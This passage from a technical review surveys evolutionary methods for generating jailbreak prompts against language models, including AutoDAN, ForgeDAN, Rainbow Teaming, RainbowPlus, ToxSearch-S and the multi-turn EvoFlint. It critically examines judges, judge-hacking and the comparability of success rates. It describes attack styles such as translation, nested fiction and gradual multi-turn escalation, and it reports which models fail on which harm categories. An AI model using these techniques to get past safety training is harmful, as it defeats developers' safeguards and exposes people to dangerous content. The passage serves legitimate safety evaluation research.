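The researchers then changed how the search chose parents for a simulated walking robot. Making the best performers about seven times as likely to become parents as the worst barely changed the archive's total score, which was 4.04 million, compared with 4.02 million with equal chances. Making them about 22,000 times as likely reduced the score by 64%. The best performance was almost unchanged, but coverage dropped from almost 100% to 52%. Favouring parents with either long or short ancestries didn't help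 either. Both methods scored about 1% below equal chances, which was within the variation between runs.

Calamita and colleagues wanted to find failures, but they ran their experiments on standard benchmarks (a simulated arm and two walking robots) rather than safety tests. They tried the changes to parent selection on only one of the walking robots. Strong favouritism clearly reduced variety on that robot, but the experiment can't show whether a mild preference for near-failures would help when failures are rare.

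## Genetic algorithms that generate jailbreak prompts

Researchers also use genetic algorithms to evolve jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model give output its safety training should prevent. The language model is the system under test, and a scenario is a harmful request plus the text placed around it. Because the tester plays the attacker, researchers call a failure of the model a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the chosen judge counts as successful.

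Testers can measure the gap between two cars in a driving simulator in metres, but they have no such measure for the harm in a piece of text, so they use substitutes that are easier to compute.

### An agreeable opening and a missing apology

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which later studies often use as a baseline, evolves prompts to raise the probability that the model opens its response by agreeing to help. A language model produces text piece by piece and gives every possible next piece a probability, so the program can calculate the probability of an agreeable opening by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. Suppose the model refuses every prompt in the population, but the agreeable opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000 with prompt A and 1 in 1,000 with prompt B. The fitness is the logarithm of the probability, about −9.2 for A and −6.9 for B, so the search breeds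 from B.

AutoDAN's oracle counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, such as an apology.

Neither rule checks for harmful content. A model can open agreeably and then change the subject, and a response without an apology can still be useless. For a harmless illustration, imagine a model whose developers have forbidden it to give out pancake recipes. Phrase matching gets two of these four responses wrong:

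| | Usable recipe | No usable recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **No refusal phrase** | Ingredients and steps. Counted as a success, correctly. | Cheerful agreement, then a history of pancakes. Counted as a success, wrongly. |
| **Refusal phrase** | An apology for the delay, then the full recipe. Counted as a refusal, wrongly. | An apology and nothing else. Counted as a refusal, correctly. |

Errors in judging whether a jailbreak succeeded can cancel out. If ten of 100 responses are wrongly counted as successes and another ten are wrongly counted as failures, the measured success rate is correct even though 20 verdicts are wrong.

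Liu and colleagues knew that phrase matching was imprecise, so they also had a language model check whether each response essentially answered the request. They used 520 requests from a collection called AdvBench. GCG, their main rival, uses the model's gradients to guide its search and often produces gibberish. Each cell shows the success rate under phrase matching, then under the second check:

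| Method | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 34.2% → 33.9% | 36.2% → 35.4% | 2.3% → 3.5% |
| GCG | 97.1% → 87.5% | 98.1% → 97.5% | 45.4% → 43.1% |
| AutoDAN, simple version | 97.3% → 95.0% | 98.3% → 94.6% | 56.2% → 58.5% |
| AutoDAN, full version | 97.7% → 91.7% | 98.5% → 93.7% | 60.8% → 65.6% |

For the full version of AutoDAN, the second check removes a net 31 successes on Vicuna and adds a net 25 on Llama 2, so both kinds of error probably occurred. These changes are modest but large enough to reorder methods with similar scores. On Guanaco, AutoDAN is just ahead of GCG under phrase matching but behind it under the second check. The full and simple versions of AutoDAN also switch order on Vicuna.

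All three models date from 2023 and are long superseded. Llama 2 also ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. Liu and colleagues report that their algorithm does poorly when Llama 2 has a robust system prompt. They compare this to a vanishing gradient, where the score gives the search almost no direction.

### Scoring the content

Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to measure the content of the response. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to decide whether the response is a refusal, and to rate how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

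(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague but plausible pancake recipe with ratings of 2 and 4 would get (0.25 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.5. The history of pancakes would get close to 0.

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and took the median rating as the truth. They then compared several judges with it. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

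| Judge | Average overstatement (scale 0 to 1) | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier set of instructions | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching inflated the scores and tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones, so a researcher who used it to choose between attacks would have done better by choosing at random.

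Souly and colleagues' explanation is that the attacks that best overcome refusals also tend to make the model's answers worse, which phrase matching can't detect. They tested this on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak because further training has undone its safety training. The jailbreaks that most often stopped other models from refusing tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

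*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts a jailbreak as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does it badly. Malicious code with bugs in it still counts, whereas StrongREJECT would give it a lower score. The HarmBench rule suits a developer who wants to know whether safety training holds, because incompetence doesn't make a model pass. A weak model could look safe under StrongREJECT, but its successor could be dangerous once it writes better code. StrongREJECT is useful for estimating how much an attacker would gain today.

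HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for phrase matching. For responses that refuse at first and then comply, such as an apology followed by a recipe, the classifier was correct 96% of the time and phrase matching 45%. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the length at which the tester cuts off a response can change the success rate measured with phrase matching by up to 30%. For example, a short cut-off may end the response before the refusal appears.

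AutoDAN's success rate in HarmBench was 66.0% on Vicuna 7B and 0.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 97.7% and 60.8% in the original paper. The difference on Vicuna is largely due to HarmBench's mix of requests, rather than to phrase matching alone. A quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests ask for copyrighted text, and a success there requires the model to reproduce the actual text. AutoDAN managed that 1% of the time. On the 200 requests most like the original ones, it succeeded 89.5% of the time, close to the 91.7% that Liu and colleagues found with their second check.

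### One set of responses, three judges

To isolate the effect of the judge, a tester has to score the same responses again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did this for eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 AdvBench requests. Their judges were phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. These are some of their success rates:

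| Attack and model | Phrase matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| AutoDAN, Qwen3 8B | 86% | 16% | 46% |
| No attack, Vicuna 7B | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Translation into rarer languages, all three models | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Nested fictional scenario, all three models | 66% | 0% | 37% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under phrase matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

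The classifier counts translation attacks as successful far more often than the Qwen3 judge does, and fictional scenarios far less often, so it isn't simply stricter. Without human labels for each response, the study can't establish which judge is right about AutoDAN on Vicuna, where they differ by 60 percentage points. By the Qwen3 judge, Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests without an attack and 64% with AutoDAN, so AutoDAN added 40 percentage points.

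The first row helps to explain the sharp drop on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues reported a 60.8% success rate there with phrase matching, and Nguyen and colleagues got 4% with the same kind of rule, so the judge can't account for the gap. The set-ups differed in other ways, including the number of requests and the text-generation settings, and any of these might be responsible.

### Compliance and harm as separate questions

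ForgeDAN, a successor to AutoDAN, changes both halves of the failure definition. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FORGEDAN*, use one classifier to decide whether the model refused or complied and another to decide whether the content is safe or harmful:

| | Safe content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | Refusal | Refusal with traces of harm, not counted |
| **Complies** | Compliant but safe, not counted | Success |

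The history of pancakes no longer counts as a success. The apology followed by a full recipe may not count, because if the first classifier labels it a refusal, the attack is scored as a failure even though the user has the recipe. The table also doesn't show whether harmful content is usable, so an answer that sounds dangerous but is entirely wrong can count as a success.

ForgeDAN's fitness function measures how close the response is in meaning to an example of a harmful answer. This rewards content where AutoDAN rewards an opening. Cheng and colleagues compared the two on the 520 AdvBench requests. The last column shows what happened when they reused AutoDAN's prompts on requests other than the ones they had evolved for:

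| Model | ForgeDAN | AutoDAN | AutoDAN, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7% | 16.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.3% | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.5% | 26.5% | 62.9% |
| TranSpec-13B (a specialised private model) | 55.0% | 44.6% | 43.5% |

In the Qwen2.5 row, AutoDAN's prompts did more than twice as well on other requests as on the ones they evolved for, which is odd because a prompt should usually work best on its original request. This suggests that something limited AutoDAN in the direct comparison, so the gap of 61 percentage points probably overstates ForgeDAN's advantage.

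In a cleaner test, Cheng and colleagues replaced one part of ForgeDAN at a time. With AutoDAN's fitness function, ForgeDAN's success rate fell from 98.3% to 5.8% on Gemma 2 and from 55.0% to 12.1% on TranSpec-13B. When they kept ForgeDAN's own fitness function but replaced its two classifiers with phrase matching, the rate on Qwen2.5 fell from 87.5% to 1.9%.

The second result is surprising because phrase matching usually inflates success rates. The drop probably occurs because the judge also determines when the search stops. With phrase matching, the search can stop at the first response without an apology, however empty it is. If the two classifiers still made the final count, they would reject most of these responses. The drop therefore measures how a bad judge affects the search, not how many successes phrase matching would report.

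ForgeDAN normally uses the same judge to stop the search and to count successes, so the judge's mistakes can inflate the success rate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless responses. A search that shows it up to 20 independent harmless responses, and stops at the first one it accepts, will report a success about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Feldt's aircraft brakes got their perfect results through the same kind of exploitation of a score. HarmBench therefore supplies a separate classifier for use during the search and forbids attackers to optimise against the one that does the final scoring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls the problem "judge-hacking" and notes that it can happen without a deliberate attack on the judge, because generating many candidates is enough to collect its mistakes.

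### How often model judges are wrong

Language models have mostly replaced phrase lists as judges. People have checked the models' verdicts in several studies, and the errors go in both directions.

For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers re-examined all 84 responses on which the automatic judge and the first human label disagreed. Without seeing either verdict, they found that the judge had missed 58 successful jailbreaks and reported 8 false successes, so it had understated the success rate. In the other 18 cases, the judge was right and the first human label was wrong. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, people agreed with two judges on 94% and 98% of the sampled verdicts. In every disagreement, the judge had wrongly reported a success. The study counted an attack as successful only if it had a visible effect when the agent ran, and the judges sometimes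 reported effects that hadn't happened.

Judges' verdicts can also depend on features unrelated to harm. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of the responses in a test set could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the responses to fool the judge, some judges classified every harmful response as safe. They warn that a low attack success rate under such a judge can give a false sense of security.

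An imperfect judge can still support a sound conclusion. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, the judge's labels matched a person's on only 80% of 250 responses, a sample chosen to include many borderline cases. Using the human labels instead would have changed the success rates by between −3 and +7 percentage points and left the study's main rankings the same. The judge's errors were spread fairly evenly across the conditions compared.

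Uneven errors do more damage, even when the judge is equally accurate overall. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two models that both produce harmful responses to half of all requests. A judge with 80% accuracy on each reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Here is how that can happen with 100 responses from each model:

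| | Harmful responses caught (of 50) | Harmless responses wrongly flagged (of 50) | Reported success rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 | 8 | 46% | 80 |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 60% | 80 |

Model B looks less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

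### When two success rates can be compared

Even a perfect judge wouldn't make all published success rates comparable, because many papers count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier paper used that many responses per request to test its own method, which scored 89%, and only one per request to test GCG, which scored 31%. The paper concluded that its method was more effective, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the extra attempts.

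They then sent unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with settings that made its responses vary a lot. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with the same requests and about 50 attempts each, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, and many stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence that the best method works better than repetition. Unless an attack clearly outperforms repetition, its results don't show that its prompts add anything.

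Changing the number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a method that rewrites the request beat the fictional scenario on Vicuna by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each method at most five responses, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. In that second comparison, the rewriting method had one starting point instead of five as well as far fewer attempts, so it's unclear which change lowered its score.

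Testers also need to check that the requests are really forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities, on which an earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a model that answers those two is working as intended.

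Success rates also go out of date. Souly and colleagues found that GCG worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because developers had trained the newer models against it. The AutoDAN and ForgeDAN results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, most of them small, so they can't be used to estimate how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

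Nguyen and colleagues repeated the resampling test on Llama 2 with 100 responses per request at an ordinary setting. The success rate was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers also read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. AutoDAN had scored 0% on this model under the Qwen3 judge, but with only one final response per request. A fair comparison would also give AutoDAN's prompts 100 responses each.

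## Rainbow Teaming and later maps of language-model failures

AutoDAN and ForgeDAN evolve attacks on one harmful request at a time. A developer may also want to know which kinds of harm a model handles worst and which ways of asking get past its safety training. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, looked for both at once by applying MAP-Elites to prompts. The name refers to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The study of football positions, also led by Samvelyan, inspired the method.

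### One prompt for each risk and style

The archive is a grid of 100 cells, with ten kinds of risk on one axis and ten styles of request on the other. The risks include fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and the styles include slang, role play and technical language. Each cell holds one prompt. Language models do the mutation and the scoring, and each round has five steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random and choose a different cell for its offspring, favouring cells where the search has done badly so far.
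2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk and then to fit its style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. Send it to the model under test and record the response.
5. Have another language model, the judge, compare this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. The judge makes the comparison several times, in both orders, and the prompt that wins the majority keeps the cell.

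Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before rewriting the prompt and never checks that the result fits that cell. Samvelyan and colleagues did this to avoid a classifier's errors and to keep the mutator from neglecting whole categories. The labels on the map therefore describe what the mutator was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote.

They measured success in two ways, one of which partly makes up for this. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, counted a response as a success only if it violated the rule for that cell's own risk. GPT-4 counted any unsafe response.

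After 2,000 rounds, the success rate as judged by GPT-4 was about 92% for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. This rate is the share of cells where the surviving prompt worked, not the share of all attempts that worked. Each round produced a batch of 32 prompts, so a run generated about 64,000, or 640 per cell on average. Newer models have long since replaced all four models, so these figures are now historical.

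The rate also depended on a broad definition of failure, since GPT-4's instructions covered any offensive or inappropriate language on the ten topics. In another experiment, the search had to elicit 100 specific harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark. It generated 1,000 prompts, and a prompt succeeded if any of four responses was harmful. 66 prompts succeeded according to Llama Guard, and 8 according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its attack on a single request, had only 14 and 1 successes under the same classifiers, with the same mutator and 2,000 prompts.

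### What the parts contribute

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions, one that ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cell. Both reduced versions had lower success rates on Llama 2 7B, so the search benefits from adapting a prompt that works for one kind of harm to another.

The same benefit appeared in a harmless task, a search for trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. The full method filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for the version that started from scratch.

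Removing the similarity check in step 3 raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much more alike. Their shared wording, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the check, the search could copy an effective prompt into many cells with only small changes. A tester who looked only at the success rate would prefer this version, although its successes contain fewer distinct failures.

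The result also depended on the system prompt. With Llama 2's original system prompt, which stressed safety, the success rate was 51% according to GPT-4 and 74% according to Llama Guard. Meta had withdrawn that system prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

### Trying one model's archive on another

A developer might hope to save time by reusing an archive from another model. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by running each finished archive on the other models and on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded, according to Llama Guard, with four responses allowed per prompt:

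| Archive evolved against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts were about half as successful on a new model as on the one they had evolved against. They transferred better from the more resistant Llama models to Mistral and Vicuna than in the other direction. Prompts from the Llama 3 8B archive succeeded on GPT-4o 66% of the time, although the search had never used GPT-4o.

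Llama 2 failed on only 1% of the prompts in the archive evolved against Mistral, but on 95% of those in the archive evolved against Llama 2 itself. A developer who had tested Llama 2 only with Mistral's archive would have thought it almost completely safe. The judge evaluates only the responses of the model under test, so a prompt can keep its cell in a weak model's archive even if a more resistant model would refuse it.

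### Repairing a model with its own failures

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the archives as training material. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts, and had a larger Llama 2 model write a safe refusal for each prompt in 12 of the archives. They then fine-tuned the small model on these refusals and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three archives:

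| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Attack success, Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Attack success in a renewed search, GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

Only one or two of the 300 prompts still worked on the repaired model. But these prompts closely resembled the training data, because both came from the same kind of search against the original model. A new search against the repaired model succeeded in 39% of cells, down from 92% before the repair. The repair helped, but the 0.3% success rate on the 300 prompts greatly overstates the improvement. The researchers expected further rounds of searching and training to help more, but they didn't test this.

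The model's ordinary abilities barely changed. Its automatic helpfulness score fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513, which the researchers attributed to training only on adversarial prompts. None of these tests directly measures how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Training only on refusals is likely to cause this problem, which was the reason Meta had withdrawn the old system prompt.

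Meta used Rainbow Teaming for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical report, lists it among several techniques for generating extra adversarial examples for safety training. Meta also trained on borderline examples and measured false refusals alongside harmful responses. The report doesn't separate Rainbow Teaming's effect from that of the other techniques, so it doesn't show how much the method improved Llama 3.

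### Thousands of prompts in the same grid

Rainbow Teaming discards a prompt when a better one takes its cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the grid but lets each cell hold any number of prompts. A small version of Llama Guard estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, and *RainbowPlus* keeps every prompt whose response scores above 0.6. This score replaces Rainbow Teaming's pairwise comparisons, which would be slow with many prompts in each cell. Each round also produces 20 new candidates.

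They tested four models with starting prompts from six collections. The summary of the paper puts two results for Ministral 8B side by side, 10,418 prompts instead of 100 and a success rate of 95.55% instead of 54.36%. The two results come from different versions of the method. These are the success rates for one of the collections:

| Version | Prompts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, rerun | 100 | 54.4% |
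| RainbowPlus, all prompts | about 10,400 | 87.4% |
| RainbowPlus, highest-scoring prompt in each cell | up to 100 | 95.6% |

The rerun of Rainbow Teaming used a mutator with 3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the original. It succeeded between 3% and 14% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, far below the rates Samvelyan and colleagues reported for any of their four models. The weaker mutator probably explains part of that gap, so the comparison may overstate RainbowPlus's advantage. RainbowPlus also ran for about seven times as long on Gemma.

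An archive of 10,418 prompts has about 100 per cell, and many of them could be variations on the same attack. Dang and colleagues report that RainbowPlus matched Rainbow Teaming's diversity, but because diversity is slow to measure, they calculated it only for the version with one prompt per cell. Their result doesn't show how varied the full archive was.

RainbowPlus also succeeded 81.1% of the time on HarmBench's 400 requests, averaged across 12 models. The rate was 94% on ten open models, most of them from 2023, but only 29% on GPT-4o Mini. On GPT-4.1 Nano it was 6%, compared with 20.5% for a rival method, AutoDAN-Turbo.

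### Groups that form during the search

In both methods, people choose the axes before the search begins. In three studies from 2026, the program instead forms its own groups of similar prompts, called species, during the search. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) introduced the method in January as ToxSearch-S. It extends ToxSearch, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a model respond with toxic language. A prompt's fitness is the toxicity of the response, as scored by Google's Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments.

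The best-scoring prompt in each species is its leader. The program compares each new prompt with the leaders, using

distance = 0.7 × difference in meaning + 0.3 × difference in moderation scores

where both differences run from 0 to 1. The first compares the prompts, and the second compares the responses on eight Perspective scores. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Suppose a prompt differs from the nearest leader by 0.2 in meaning and 0.1 in moderation scores. The distance is 0.17, so it joins. If the difference in meaning were 0.4, the distance would be 0.31, and the prompt would go into a reserve, where it might later help to start a new species. A species that goes seven generations without improvement stops supplying parents.

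In each of five runs against Llama 3.1 8B, ToxSearch-S formed 12 to 28 species. The highest toxicity score was 0.73, compared with 0.47 for ToxSearch without species. The gain was limited to the most extreme responses, as the most toxic 5% began at about 0.30 with either method.

A June comparison didn't show this advantage. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared ToxSearch-S with ToxSearch and RainbowPlus, using the same starting prompts and Perspective score. Each method had seven runs of about 1,000 tests. The differences in peak toxicity weren't statistically significant, and ToxSearch-S had the lowest median. It also took longer to find toxic responses. The January comparison had fixed the number of generations rather than the number of tests, which may have favoured ToxSearch-S.

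RainbowPlus and ToxSearch-S each found more variety by one measure. Among each run's 50 most toxic prompts, those from RainbowPlus were further apart in meaning on average, while those from ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters. A cluster needed at least three prompts close together, so counting clusters suits ToxSearch-S, which collects similar prompts around leaders. An unusual prompt with no near neighbours would add nothing to the count.

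With four parallel processes, ToxSearch-S finished 3.2 times as fast and ended with more species, but peak toxicity didn't reliably increase. Parallel processes change the order in which results arrive, which affects how they are grouped into species.

In November, Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, looked at the grouping itself. They measured similarity in two ways, either by closeness in meaning or by whether a language model judged that each prompt implied the other. They also formed groups in two ways. One method gathers prompts around a leader. The other links neighbours into chains, so two very different prompts can share a group if enough intermediate prompts connect them. They first applied all four combinations to the same 3,139 prompts, then used each one in ten new searches of 2,000 tests:

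| Similarity and grouping | Groups among the 3,139 prompts | Members off topic | Median groups in a new search | Median score of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, leaders | 356 | 0.1% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Meaning, chains | 167 | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leaders | 463 | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, chains | 10 | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |
| No groups | – | – | – | 0.60 |

The same prompts therefore contained between 10 and 463 kinds of attack, depending on the definition of similarity. In the last combination, a single group mixed unrelated topics and held 96% of the prompts that belonged to any group.

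More groups didn't mean a higher median score either. The two versions with chains had the same median, although the one using similarity of meaning had 55 groups and the one using implication had 2. The advantage of chains over leaders was too uncertain to rely on. In the similarity version, 21 groups had a best score of 0.9 or more, and they covered 20 topics. In the implication version, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from the same starting question. In every version, the top prompts became more alike in meaning as the search went on.

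### Maps of conversations

All these methods send the model one message at a time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's red team for Llama 3 had found that longer conversations tend to produce more harmful output. A person can start with harmless messages and approach the forbidden subject so gradually that no single message looks dangerous.

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), published by the company Reinforce Labs in September, evolves plans for such conversations. A plan divides the conversation into phases, each with an aim and a maximum number of turns. A language model without safety training acts as the attacker and improvises the wording. Mutation can rewrite a phase or change the order, and crossover combines phases from two plans. A conversation has at most ten turns and ends early if the model refuses three times in a row.

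The search has two objectives: the share of trials that end in a violation and the highest severity that any response reached. The second objective can rank plans even when none succeeds, because a plan that gets partial help before a refusal scores higher than one that gets only refusals.

The archive has six fixed categories of risk, each with room for 15 plans. Within each category, groups of plans emerge without predefined styles. A new plan can enter if no existing plan beats it on both performance and novelty. Novelty depends on how much a plan's description differs from those of similar plans. Comparing descriptions is quick, but two plans with different descriptions could lead to much the same conversation.

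Qiao and colleagues ran five generations against each of four models and measured success on 159 HarmBench requests. The best earlier method in their comparison was X-Teaming, which makes new conversation plans for every request:

| Model | EvoFlint | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% |
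| Mean | 72.1% | 44.0% |

X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers stopped. Each method ran with its default settings, so their budgets may have differed. X-Teaming completed 155 requests on GPT-5.4, and the gap there is too large for the missing requests to explain.

The breakdown by category is more useful to a developer than the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on none of the chemical and biological requests and 9% of those about illegal activity, but on 91% of those about cybercrime. GPT-5.4 failed on 88% of the cybercrime requests and 85% of those about misinformation, but unlike Claude it also failed on 47% of the chemical and biological requests. The 159 requests fall into six categories, so each rate is based on about 27 requests on average. Qiao and colleagues think the 0% probably comes from Claude's specific safeguards, but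 say a longer search would be needed to check.

### Harms without a cell

In a fixed grid, every prompt goes into one of the cells. If a risk isn't on the axis, the search never targets it, and the finished map has no empty cell to show that the risk is missing.

Rainbow Teaming's ten risk categories omit privacy, defamation, elections and intellectual property. All four are among the 13 hazard categories that Meta used the same year to train Llama Guard 3, a newer version of its classifier. A prompt that made the model reveal someone's private details could enter the archive only under another label, such as fraud. GPT-4 might not count it as a successful attack either, because its instructions listed the same ten categories. The measured attack success rate could therefore have been 0% for a model that leaked private data.

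Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that future versions could discover categories automatically. Dang and colleagues say much the same about RainbowPlus. But researchers still use fixed grids. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (June 2026) sorts attacks into 252 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six forms of encoding and seven categories of harm.

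Groups that form during the search avoid this problem only in part. ToxSearch-S can create a new species for an attack that nobody had thought of, but the prompt has to score well to survive, and all the prompts descend from a set of starting questions. The groups also have no names until someone reads their contents or labels them with another program. And because the search creates groups only for what it finds, it can't show what is missing. If it found nothing on self-harm, it would just return fewer groups, whereas a tester using a fixed grid would see a blank row and know to look again.

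EvoFlint's compromise makes sense because developers usually have a list of harms they must prevent, so they can fix those categories in advance. The ways of causing those harms are harder to list. But EvoFlint can't reveal a category of harm outside its fixed six. A tester could run a second search with no fixed categories and check whether the groups of failures it finds fit the list.

### When one tool defines harm

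The search also depends on the tool that scores the responses. To test optimising a score directly, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that a response was unsafe. The success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, and the prompts looked worse to the researchers. The search had found ways to get responses that Llama Guard rated as unsafe but GPT-4 did not. It also soon reached the maximum score of 1 in many cells, which left little room for improvement there.

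They could detect this because GPT-4 had no part in the search. Most of the later studies have less separation between the tool that guides the search and the one that measures the results:

| Study | Guides the search | Measures the results |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 70B, with Llama Guard helping to choose cells | GPT-4 and Llama Guard |
| RainbowPlus | Llama Guard 3, 1B version | Llama Guard 3, 8B version |
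| ToxSearch-S, January and June | Perspective | Perspective |
| Species study, November | OpenAI's moderation model | OpenAI's moderation model |
| Gemma study | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| EvoFlint | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

Dang and colleagues call the larger Llama Guard independent, but two versions of the same classifier probably make many of the same mistakes. EvoFlint's judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the four models under test, so it judged its own responses. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how much their results depend on the judge.

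Perspective measures a narrower kind of harm than the other tools. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. This definition suits a comment section, but a model's polite explanation of how to commit fraud would probably score low, and an insult to the user would score high. ToxSearch-S would breed from the insult and tend to discard the fraud explanation, so its species can only be varieties of offensive language.

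A search can also exploit a tool's biases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes two sentences that differed only in how the speaker introduced themselves. Google's Perspective gave a 32% probability of toxicity when the speaker was a Black woman and 3% when the speaker was a French man. The example is old, and Google may have corrected it since. But if a tool has this kind of bias, a prompt could gain fitness by making the model mention certain groups, even if the response became no more abusive.

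The November study replaced Perspective with the "illicit" score from OpenAI's moderation model, which is meant to detect advice on wrongdoing. In the version that used implication and chains, the high-scoring prompts were mainly about cyber abuse and fraud. That may reflect weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B, the model under test, or what the score rewards, and a single score isn't enough to tell which. OpenAI can also update the moderation model without changing its name, so a later run might use a different definition of failure.

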